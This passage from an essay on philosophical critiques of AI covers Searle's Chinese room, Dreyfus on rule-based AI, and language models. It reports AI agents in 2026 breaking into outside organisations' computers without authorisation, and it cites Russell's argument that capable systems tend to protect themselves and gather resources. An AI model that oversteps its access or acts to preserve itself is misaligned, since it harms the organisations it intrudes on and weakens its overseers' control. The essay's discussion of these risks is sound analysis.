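2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, so they have meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

The room supports the third premise because Searle has all the syntax and none of the meaning. Some critics attack the first premise instead, arguing that although a program lying on a shelf may be pure syntax, a running computer is a physical machine whose states cause other states. David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could reply that the flour and the oven make the cake crumbly, and that the brain's biology does the same for the mind.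 Still, the parody shows that, besides the three premises, the conclusion needs the assumption that having a mind depends on what a system is made of, and not just on how its parts affect one another.

Searle defended that assumption by distinguishing simulation from duplication. Some critics had proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that the man in the room could do the same with water pipes and valves, and that nobody would think the pipes understood Chinese. He often pointed out that a computer model of digestion will not digest a pizza. But the distinction doesn't always hold. An artificial heart really pumps blood, and a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums. Chalmers suggested that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how the system is organised. Searle and his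 critics disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or arithmetic, and the thought experiment doesn't settle that question.

### Deep Blue and the Chess Room

Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title *I Married a Computer*. Kurzweil's book emphasized Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so Searle explained how the machine chose its moves.

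In chess both players can see the whole position, so a player could in principle work out every possible continuation, but there are far too many to do so in practice. If each side always had just eight moves to choose from, there would be almost 69 billion sequences of twelve moves. Searle thought a good human player might calculate a few hundred positions. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second. According to press accounts, it searched twelve moves ahead, counting both sides, and as many as forty in some positions.

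A scoring function then gave each final position a score. Losing the queen lowered the score, capturing the opponent's queen raised it, and IBM claimed that the function used about 8,000 factors. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move, until it had a score for every move it could make next. It played the move with the highest score.

Searle argued that Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess, because to the machine the symbols might as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He adapted his thought experiment into the Chess Room, where a man who has never learned chess receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks them up in a book and passes back other symbols. The symbols describe positions and moves, and if the book is good enough, he wins. People outside conclude that he is a fine player, but he understands nothing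 about chess. Alan Turing had described nearly the same arrangement in 1948, when he wrote a chess program for a person to carry out with pencil and paper.

Searle concluded that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers who built Deep Blue. Yet none of them could have beaten Kasparov without the machine, and they didn't know which moves it would make. Deep Blue played chess better than its makers, whether or not it understood the game, and Good's machine would likewise outperform its makers at engineering.

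### What Searle granted

In the review, Searle accepted for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil predicted about computing power, and assumed that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can and will do". He then called these successes irrelevant to the questions about consciousness and cognition that concerned him. He wrote that because nobody knew how the brain produces consciousness, nobody had reason to think that a faster computer was any closer to producing it.

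He could concede so much because he thought "intelligence" had two meanings. Searle called a feature observer-independent if it exists whatever anyone thinks about it, such as a mountain's mass, and observer-relative if it exists only because people treat something a certain way, such as a piece of paper being a dollar bill. He was more intelligent than his dog in an observer-independent sense, because he had mental processes that the dog lacked. A chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov only in the observer-relative sense that it gets results people want. Searle considered this second use legitimate, as long as nobody took it for a discovery about minds.

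The distinction is a serious problem for Kurzweil's promise of immortality through scanned brains and backup copies. If Searle is right, the copy may talk exactly as the person did but feel nothing, in which case anyone who gives up the original brain dies. Kurzweil predicted that the machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already make his computer print "I am conscious". Lanier also objected to theories that leave out subjective experience.

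### The exchange with Kurzweil and Moravec

The New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's reply on 20 May 1999, with an answer from Searle. Kurzweil complained that Searle had attacked a caricature and ignored his plan to copy the brain. Searle answered that Kurzweil's book contained almost nothing about how the brain works.

Kurzweil first argued that the Chinese room scenario contradicts itself, because something that does not understand a language cannot answer questions in it convincingly. A competent questioner would soon expose it. He also gave a version of the systems reply, in which the man in the room is only the central processing unit, which carries out instructions, and the understanding is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes he would have to make. Kurzweil wrote that he himself understood English although none of his neurons did.

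Searle had heard the systems reply before 1980, and had answered it by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man is then the entire system, but he still doesn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. In 1999 Searle explained that the man cannot understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has no way either. He added that he had never supposed a person could really carry out billions of steps. His claim was that no amount of symbol manipulation constitutes meaning.

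This reply assumes that the whole system can have no understanding that the man lacks, which Kurzweil had denied. The memorising version is harder to answer, but the philosophers Ned Block and David Cole argued in response that there would then be two minds in one head. If asked in English what he had for breakfast, the man would report his own breakfast, but if asked in Chinese, he would give the program's answer, which describes a different life. The English speaker's failure to understand the Chinese answers therefore leaves open whether a second mind understands them. Many readers find that second mind no easier to believe in than a room that understands.

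In his other main reply, Kurzweil agreed that a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza but said that a well-designed artificial one would. He said he was predicting a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, which he considered a third category besides simulation and the real thing. Searle called the phrase ambiguous and asked what was supposed to be equivalent to what. He said his pocket calculator was equivalent or superior to him at producing answers, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he had while doing sums. Searle had the stronger argument here. An artificial stomach digests because it does chemically what a stomach does, and he had already said in his review that an artificial brain made of other materials might be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He denied only that a program could provide those powers by itself.

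Moravec also wrote to the magazine and published the letter on his own website. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, Moravec (1999) estimated that the man in the room would need perhaps 50,000 years of work for every second of intelligent conversation. (His own figure for the brain's computing power implies about three million years if the man carries out one instruction a second.) He thought Searle was looking for the understanding in the wrong place, since it would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on a mountain of paper and none of it would be in the man's brain. Programmers were used to this idea, he wrote, because the same pattern in a computer's memory can be a number one day and a snippet of sound the next.

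Moravec also tried to explain how a machine's experience could be more than an outsider's interpretation. Observers attribute beliefs and feelings to a machine that converses well, and they may also attribute to it the ability to make such attributions. The machine can then attribute beliefs and feelings to itself, and Moravec thought this self-attribution gives any mind, biological or electronic, an inner life. A critic like Searle would ask whether the machine really attributes anything to itself, or only produces symbols that people interpret that way.

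Searle also argued against Moravec that if computation depends on interpretation, even the molecules in a wall run a word processor under some interpretation, so computation cannot explain minds. Moravec was willing to accept that there may be minds in rocks, but he wrote that the interpretations that would reveal them are too complicated for anyone to use. Block and Chalmers instead denied that the wall runs a word processor. A computer running a program would have gone through different states, in ways the program describes, if its input had been different, and a wall doesn't meet this condition.

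The debate continued in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a volume edited by Jay Richards in which Kurzweil answered his critics. His chapter, *Locked in his Chinese Room*, argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains cannot understand anything, since neurons work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle would reply that we know brains produce understanding, however they do it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kurzweil conceded that the computers of 2002 did not understand language, and took their inability to hold a convincing conversation as evidence. He expected future machines to succeed with massively parallel methods closer to the brain's. Searle had dismissed this kind of hope in his 1999 review, arguing that an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

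### Danger without consciousness

Searle did not consider in his 1999 review whether machines might escape human control, because he saw no conflict between people and machines in Kurzweil's future, where the two merge. But his concession matters a great deal for the five premises of the runaway argument, because he accepted the forecast of ever more capable machines for the sake of argument and did not object to the premises that machines could improve their own design and that the gains would compound. He could deny that a computer literally designs anything, just as he denied that Deep Blue literally played chess, but a factory could still build a chip from the computer's output, and if that chip was faster, the next computer would be too.

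Searle compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football through any defence, and said that the robot would have no significance for human football. That may be right, but the robot would still be dangerous to anyone in its way.

In October 2014 he finally addressed the danger directly. *What Your Computer Can't Know*, also in The New York Review of Books, discussed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes how a machine far more capable than people might take control of the world. Searle accepted that a computer doesn't need to be conscious to fly an aeroplane or drive a car, but he thought consciousness did matter for Bostrom's warning. A "maliciously motivated superintelligence" would need real malice, he argued, and real malice requires consciousness. Computers, in his view, have no beliefs, desires or motives, so he concluded that the idea of their setting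 out to destroy us was unrealistic.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was backwards. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars can kill people without being conscious, which is why Google had put so much effort into making them safe, and computers that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous. Most of the dangers he listed require no malice. A system built to win people's approval might start altering those people, and people competing with one another might use powerful machines carelessly.

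The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that Bostrom had anticipated the objection. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes a footnote in which he calls the question of a machine's "true intentionality" irrelevant to his book. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. Bostrom was worried about a system that is very good at making plans and predicting their results but has been given the wrong goal, and he did not assume that it would be any more conscious than Deep Blue.

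The same reply quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, on how a machine without malice could do harm. If a system tries to get the highest possible score, and its designers' formula for the score leaves out some things people care about, the system will often push those things to extreme values when this raises the score even slightly. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. MIRI's reply also gives a less exotic example from 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

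Searle's answer to cases like these was that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone they see, but machines would not do it on their own initiative. This counts against stories in which robots begin to resent their masters. But the robots' victims would be killed in either case, and the two cases are hard to distinguish for a neural network, because training can produce behaviour that no programmer wrote or intended. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation, and METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, published an independent account of one of them in August. The affected organisations could count the intrusions as harm without knowing whether the agents had real motives. The incidents show that Searle's reassurance fails, though they do not prove that a runaway will happen, since none of them shows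 machines redesigning themselves at a growing pace.

Chalmers had shown how to avoid this dispute in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He believed that a system with the right computational structure would have a mind, but for the argument about an intelligence explosion he proposed to measure intelligence by behaviour alone. In a passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". One participant in that discussion also found Searle's support for his claim about motives weak. Searle had compared human thought with a spell-checking program, which does little to show that every possible program must lack motives.

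Consciousness could still matter if a machine needed something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, which MIRI conceded nobody can rule out. If so, and if programs cannot produce consciousness, computers could not plan as well as people. That would be a real objection to the runaway argument. It would also bring Searle close to Penrose, but Searle could not adopt it without giving up his thought experiment, in which a system that understands nothing answers every question perfectly.

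The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an awkward question about evolution that the same assumption creates for Searle. Natural selection can favour an animal only for what it does. If a creature without understanding could behave just as well in every situation, it would survive just as often, and it would be hard to explain why understanding evolved. Likewise, if understanding makes no difference to how well a machine works, companies choosing AI systems have no commercial reason to wait for one that understands.

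### Large language models in the room

Searle imagined rules written by programmers who knew Chinese, which is roughly how Schank's programs worked. A large language model has no such rules about hamburgers. To run one by hand, the man in the room would turn the symbols into numbers, then multiply and add them using billions of stored connection strengths, until he had a number for each symbol that might come next. He would understand no more Chinese than before, so by Searle's reasoning the change from rule-based AI to neural networks makes no difference. Long before large language models, Paul and Patricia Churchland, who worked on the philosophy of the brain, and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's, but thought that a network organised more like a brain might understand.

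Kurzweil's 2002 concession has lost its basis, because computers can now hold convincing conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT readily produced an explanation of the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", which goes somewhat beyond what Searle said a program could know. Its output also stated that it understood English, and then that Searle's argument applied to it and it did not truly understand. The encyclopedia's entry treats this contradiction as a failure that engineers might fix, but it isn't good evidence for or against understanding. What a chatbot prints about its own mind depends heavily on its training, and Searle would give a consistent answer no more weight than the words "I am conscious" on his screen.

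In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tried to make the objection testable with a thought experiment about an octopus. The New Statesman (2024) has compared it with the Chinese room. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes the place of one of the speakers. It does well at small talk. Then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and has dealt only with the form of the messages.

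Unlike Searle's argument, the octopus argument predicts a difference in behaviour, so evidence can count against it. Current language models give usable advice on questions much like the one about the bear. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the models need no real insight because their training text contains so much advice about bears and sticks, or that many models now learn from pictures as well as words. But the argument becomes a weaker guide to what machines trained on text can do as the models answer more kinds of question well.

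Whether language models mean anything by their answers depends on which theory of meaning is right. On one group of theories, a state of a system gets its meaning from its connections with the system's other states. A state means "kiwi" partly because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". A language model has an enormous number of such connections, so these theories support the view that its answers have meaning. On other theories, a state gets its meaning from causal contact with the things it represents. A model trained only on text has such contact indirectly, through the people who wrote about kiwis, and a robot with a camera would have it directly. Searle rejected both approaches. He argued that camera signals would reach the man in the room as more numbers on a tape and would mean no more to him than the Chinese did.

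Philosophers have continued to disagree about this. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They started from what the systems observably do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and objected to arguments that a model cannot think because it is "just" some low-level computation. The Chinese room lends itself to that kind of argument, since Searle asks readers to look at the mechanism and conclude that nothing in it understands Chinese.

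The neuroscientist Anil Seth took a position closer to Searle's in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). "Biological naturalism" is Searle's name for his own theory of mind. Seth distinguished intelligence from consciousness and argued that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He considered conscious AI unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Searle had said much the same about artificial brains in 1999. Neither view gives a reason to expect unconscious machines to be less capable.

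## Dreyfus and the record of rule-based AI

Searle allowed that a program might answer every question perfectly. Hubert Dreyfus, his colleague at Berkeley, thought that no program built from rules ever would, and he took much of his evidence from AI laboratories. He had studied Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who described how people deal with things in everyday life before they stop to think about them. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that he came to AI through students at MIT and his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. RAND published Hubert Dreyfus's first attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965, and a book followed in 1972. In the introduction to the book's third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called it "a view of a bygone period of history" because he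 considered the argument won.

Dreyfus used his description of everyday skill to work out where rule-based programs should fail, then went through the history of AI projects to see whether they had. He didn't claim to have proved anything impossible, and in a letter answering a review of the first edition, he conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures does not rule out intelligent machines. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. But he disputed that a computer could become intelligent by using facts and rules, however fast it ran.

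### Promises and results

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. He had some grounds for confidence. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous treatise on logic, and its successor, the General Problem Solver, could solve the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. But Newell gave up on the General Problem Solver in 1967. Dreyfus looked into Gelernter's geometry program, which a leading researcher had praised for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. But the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

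Machine translation began with a computerised dictionary in 1954. Over the next decade five US government agencies spent about $20 million on it. Computers could easily look up words but had difficulty choosing the right meaning. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen, but no dictionary contains this fact. In 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences found no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

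Dreyfus found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition all had early success with simple tasks, then diminishing returns, and stayed optimistic anyway. He also quoted an early version of the runaway scenario. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky, the head of AI research at MIT, wrote that machines might soon work on improving their own problem-solving, and that this could start a "spiral of acceleration" that would be hard to restrain. Dreyfus remarked that people were now warning about uncontrollable robots before anyone had checked Simon's predictions against the results.

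The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the first edition for The New York Review of Books, agreed that small successes had made researchers overconfident, but questioned how much this mattered. Their overconfidence matters to anyone relying on their predicted dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether the goal is reachable. Deep Blue did fulfil Simon's chess prediction in 1997, although thirty years late.

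### The game against MacHack

In 1965 Dreyfus reported that a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Richard Greenblatt of MIT then wrote a better program, MacHack, and in 1967 it beat Dreyfus. AI researchers were delighted, and the story spread that Dreyfus had said computers could not play chess and that a computer had proved him wrong.

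Dreyfus had at first only described the chess programs of the day, and he described them accurately. He was by his own account a rank amateur at chess. In his 1972 book he went further, writing that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. This forecast was wrong, as programs continued to improve by searching more positions. Deep Blue may not have played the way a grandmaster does, but Simon had predicted only that a computer would be champion.

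### Know-how and the frame problem

Rule-based AI treated common sense as a very large collection of facts, with rules for applying them. According to Dreyfus, Minsky had once hoped that ten million facts would be enough. Dreyfus thought common sense consists mostly of skills. Someone who enters an ordinary living room pays no attention to the dust, unless he is the janitor, and doesn't notice whether the windows are open unless it is hot. He learned this by crawling and walking around many rooms, and could not write it down as a list of facts.

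Even with a complete list of facts, a program would need to find the right ones at the right moment. This is a version of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in a narrower form in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, such as that painting a box doesn't move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 pairs of an action and a property, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the property unchanged. Logicians later found fairly good ways to state that everything else stays the same. Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of knowing which facts matter without checking them all, which is the problem Dreyfus emphasised.

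Dreyfus liked to illustrate his argument with children's stories. In one, Janet is about to buy Jack a kite for his birthday when Penny tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any child knows that the new kite would go back to the shop. To help a program work this out, a programmer might add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing. In a lecture in Houston, Dreyfus (1998) pointed out that this is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since somebody may already have too many marbles, or the cookie may be gigantic. Every rule added to handle an exception gives the program more to search, whereas people see what is relevant faster the more they know about a situation.

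### Five stages of skill

Dreyfus's opponents could answer that people do follow rules, only unconsciously. His brother Stuart supplied the reply, an account of how people acquire a skill. The brothers set it out in *Mind over Machine* (1986), and in chess it goes as follows:

1. A novice applies rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the value of the pieces.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that depend on the position, such as a weak king's side.
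3. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever bears on it.
4. A proficient player sees at once what the position calls for, such as an attack on the king, but still has to work out how.
5. An expert sees the move.

Dreyfus saw no reason to think that experts still use the rules they learned as novices. He wrote that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels are not now using invisible ones. Newell and Simon replied that nobody had explained how else skill could work, and described their main evidence as "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". Dreyfus and his brother suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later admitted was unconvincing.

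Simon's research supported part of Dreyfus's account of expertise. In 1973 he and William Chase showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Simon concluded that experts recognise thousands of familiar patterns, and that a program could store these patterns along with suitable moves. He and Dreyfus agreed that experts rely on recognition, but disagreed about whether recognition can be reduced to explicit features and rules.

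A neural network has since done what stage 5 describes. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained one to choose a chess move from the current position alone, without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. It learned from the evaluations of a conventional chess program that does look ahead, so it didn't acquire its skill the way a person does. But nobody gave it rules of good play. The result supports Dreyfus's description of expertise and also shows that a digital computer can have that kind of expertise.

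### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1980s researchers turned to expert systems, programs containing rules obtained by interviewing specialists. Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build intelligent machines in ten years. The Dreyfus brothers predicted that it would fail, and in 1992 the Japanese government closed the project, admitting it had had little effect on the computer market. A group at Rockefeller and Cornell gave up on a program for diagnosing blood diseases, explaining that experienced doctors recognise patterns but cannot spell out how. Dreyfus also cited the US Defense Department, which spent five years and $500 million on three goals, including a truck that could drive itself, and did not come close to any of them. He passed over some commercial successes, such as XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used for years to check that customers' orders contained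 the right parts. Checking orders was a closed problem, with the relevant facts known in advance, so XCON doesn't really count against him.

Douglas Lenat thought his predecessors had been too timid. In 1984 he began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down what people take for granted, for example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Once the collection was 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as a typical expert system, the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success. To keep searches from slowing down as the collection grew, he proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus objected that this would only give the program more facts to search, and he predicted that the dream behind Cyc would probably be over by the end of the century.

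Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of hand-written rules and facts, more than Minsky had once thought sufficient, and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work. Some companies and government agencies used it, but it never became able to educate itself from books, which confirmed Dreyfus's most specific prediction. Most AI researchers had long since moved on to neural networks.

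### Bodies and concerns

Lenat collected sentences that are hard for computers, including "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take it to be the window. Dreyfus argued that readers do this by imagining themselves in the street outside the shop, and that they know what it is like to want something on the other side of a barrier because they have bodies and wants.

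Dreyfus's critics cited Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired plenty of common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that other people moved about, and a lifetime of talking with them. The sociologist Harry Collins thought this answer overstated the body's importance. In *Embedded or embodied?*, Collins (1996) granted that Dreyfus's arguments and predictions were largely sound, but found essential faults underlying them. He thought that being embedded in a society and its language mattered most, and that Madeleine was embedded in both. Their disagreement became more important once engineers built machines that learn almost entirely from language.

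### The first-step fallacy

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus remarked that the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward reaching the moon. He later adopted Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that more of the same effort will get there. The man in the tree is closer to the moon, but he needs a different method to reach it, and he won't learn this by climbing higher.

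In 2012 Dreyfus extended his criticism to forecasts of superintelligence. He wrote that people were waiting excitedly for the singularity without any good reason to think AI was making progress toward it. He thought an old religious hope drew hard-headed materialists to the idea, since they wanted to become information and so escape death. That may be true of some of them, but their motives are not evidence about whether the forecast is correct.

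The fallacy is a fair objection to Moravec, who extrapolated from programs that follow roads to a machine with all the abilities of a person. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* makes a similar objection to later claims of a breakthrough, using the example of a monkey in a tree. But the objection also needs an argument that progress will stop short of the goal. For rule-based AI, Dreyfus had the frame problem. His argument about neural networks was weaker, and in the same year a neural network won the main contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Much of the progress since has come from larger networks, more data and faster computers. In translation and conversation, at least, progress continued. Nobody knows whether the same approach will lead to a machine that outperforms people at everything.

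### Replies from AI researchers

The first replies were angry. Participants at a RAND meeting called Dreyfus's 1965 report "sinister" and "hilariously funny". When the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider tried to defend one of its conclusions, that people and computers should work together, Seymour Papert of MIT objected to giving Dreyfus credit for anything. That conclusion has held up fairly well. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* recounts that Dreyfus advised researchers in 1965 to let computers process symbols in well-defined tasks and leave the rest to people.

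In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) replied at length that Dreyfus nearly always had his facts wrong and knew little about programming. He particularly mocked the claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert had a point, since in 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players.

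McCarthy (1986) responded more calmly in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, calling the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI approximately correct but incomplete because it left out his own 1958 proposal for programs with common sense. That proposal had looked difficult to him from the start, so he had always expected AI to be a hard scientific problem. He had never promised a chess champion in ten years, and the slow progress that embarrassed Simon did not surprise him.

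*AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus's 1965 report, concludes that computer scientists should at least have accepted that he might be partly right and watched whether the cycle he described, of success, excitement and stalling, continued. The cycle continued through the expert systems of the 1980s.

### What he said about neural networks

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks in 1992 because they showed how a machine might be skilled without rules. In *Daedalus* in 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus had described them as a rival school that relied on statistics, whereas rule-based AI relied on logic. People who credit him with foreseeing deep learning therefore have some justification, but he thought the rival school was probably just "getting its deserved chance to fail".

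Dreyfus worried first about how networks generalise from their examples. He told a story about an army network trained to detect tanks hidden in a forest, which did well until it was tested on new photographs. Somebody then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, since people who have looked for the experiment have not found it, but the problem is real. In 2018 researchers in New York found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals, and that such a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Dreyfus concluded that a network would need to share our common sense to generalise as we do, and perhaps also the size and structure of our brains.

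He had more hope for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. One such program had reached the level of a good tournament player in backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he saw two obstacles. To learn which features of a situation matter, a program would have to gather statistics on combinations of features as well as single ones, and 30 features already give more than a billion combinations. Somebody would also have to write the rule that determines the reward, which is easy for backgammon but which nobody can do for behaving sensibly among people.

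Dreyfus therefore saw a dilemma for all of AI. A rule-based system needs an explicit account of everything people understand because they are human, which nobody can write. A learning system needs enough human structure and concerns to learn what we learn, and he thought it "at least as unlikely" that anyone could build one. He still held a similar view in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus 2007), where he argued that even programs inspired by Heidegger had not solved the frame problem, and that a machine would have to be embodied very much as we are for things to matter to it as they do to us.

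Engineers have since got around much of this. Most large language models rely on attention, a method that researchers introduced for machine translation in 2014 and made the core of a new network design, the transformer, in 2017. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give the other words available to it. It learns how to do this in training, so no programmer specifies what is relevant. The basic form of attention takes a lot of computation, about a million comparisons for a passage of 1,000 words, but it does pick out the right kite. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a program can also learn the reward from people. They asked people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip, and after about 900 answers a simulated robot could do one, although nobody had defined a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots.

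Dreyfus had not foreseen that a network might pick up human concerns indirectly, from an enormous quantity of human writing. He had also written that the brain, with its hundreds of trillions of connections, gathers statistics on a scale beyond "current or foreseeable computers". The largest openly published language models of 2025 had about a trillion connection strengths, roughly a hundredth of that figure, and could converse fluently. His case against rules still holds and explains the success of neural networks rather well, but that success has mostly refuted his case against networks themselves.

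### Tests of common sense

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned sentences like Lenat's into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its questions come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque expected that a program would need to know about sizes and containers to answer reliably. At a public contest in 2016 the best program got 58 percent, not much better than guessing and far below the 90 percent required for the main prize.

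Three years later a language model with additional training on similar sentences reached 90 percent on the standard set. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop the challenge, declared it beaten. They did not conclude that machines had common sense, because they thought the test had been too easy to pass by other means, such as learning which words tend to occur together. Dreyfus would probably have agreed, but the models also answer newly invented questions of this kind, which is hard to explain by memory.

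Longer real-world tasks have been harder for language models. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, gave customers instructions to pay into a nonexistent account, did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and wrote that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. Each of these mistakes would be odd for a human shopkeeper, and together they suggest that the model lacked the sense of what matters that Dreyfus said computers were missing. But a second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools, went considerably better, so it would be rash to treat the mistakes as evidence of a permanent limit.

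Dreyfus assumed that a machine that did not share human concerns would be incompetent or, as he put it, stupid. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026 suggest that he may have been wrong. They were highly competent at the technical work but did not respect limits that almost any employee would have understood. If machines can be skilled without sharing our sense of what is appropriate, the second horn of his dilemma is more a description of what would make the runaway scenario dangerous than an argument against it.

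### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Dreyfus's emphasis on the body has held up better in robotics. In the 1980s Moravec noticed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at board games and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Robots have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though they didn't always succeed. The same year 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. Owners could arrange for a company employee wearing a headset to control it remotely for chores it had not learned.

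Driverless cars are the most successful example. In 2025 Waymo's taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities, a far harder job than the Defense Department had set for its truck. That December a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that some cars stood still and blocked the streets. In 1992 Dreyfus had warned about this sort of sudden change in surroundings and had said that people would have to step in.

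Robots that cannot reliably load a dishwasher would have trouble running factories and power stations on their own, so their clumsiness is a reason to doubt that machines could soon do without people. It is not much of an obstacle to self-improvement, because an AI system can write programs and design chips without hands.

### LeCun's criticism

Yann LeCun, who did pioneering work on neural networks for vision, is now the best-known critic of language models among AI researchers. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company built on a different approach. He argues that a system trained on text cannot reach human-level intelligence, because most of what people know about the world never gets into text. He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

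16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

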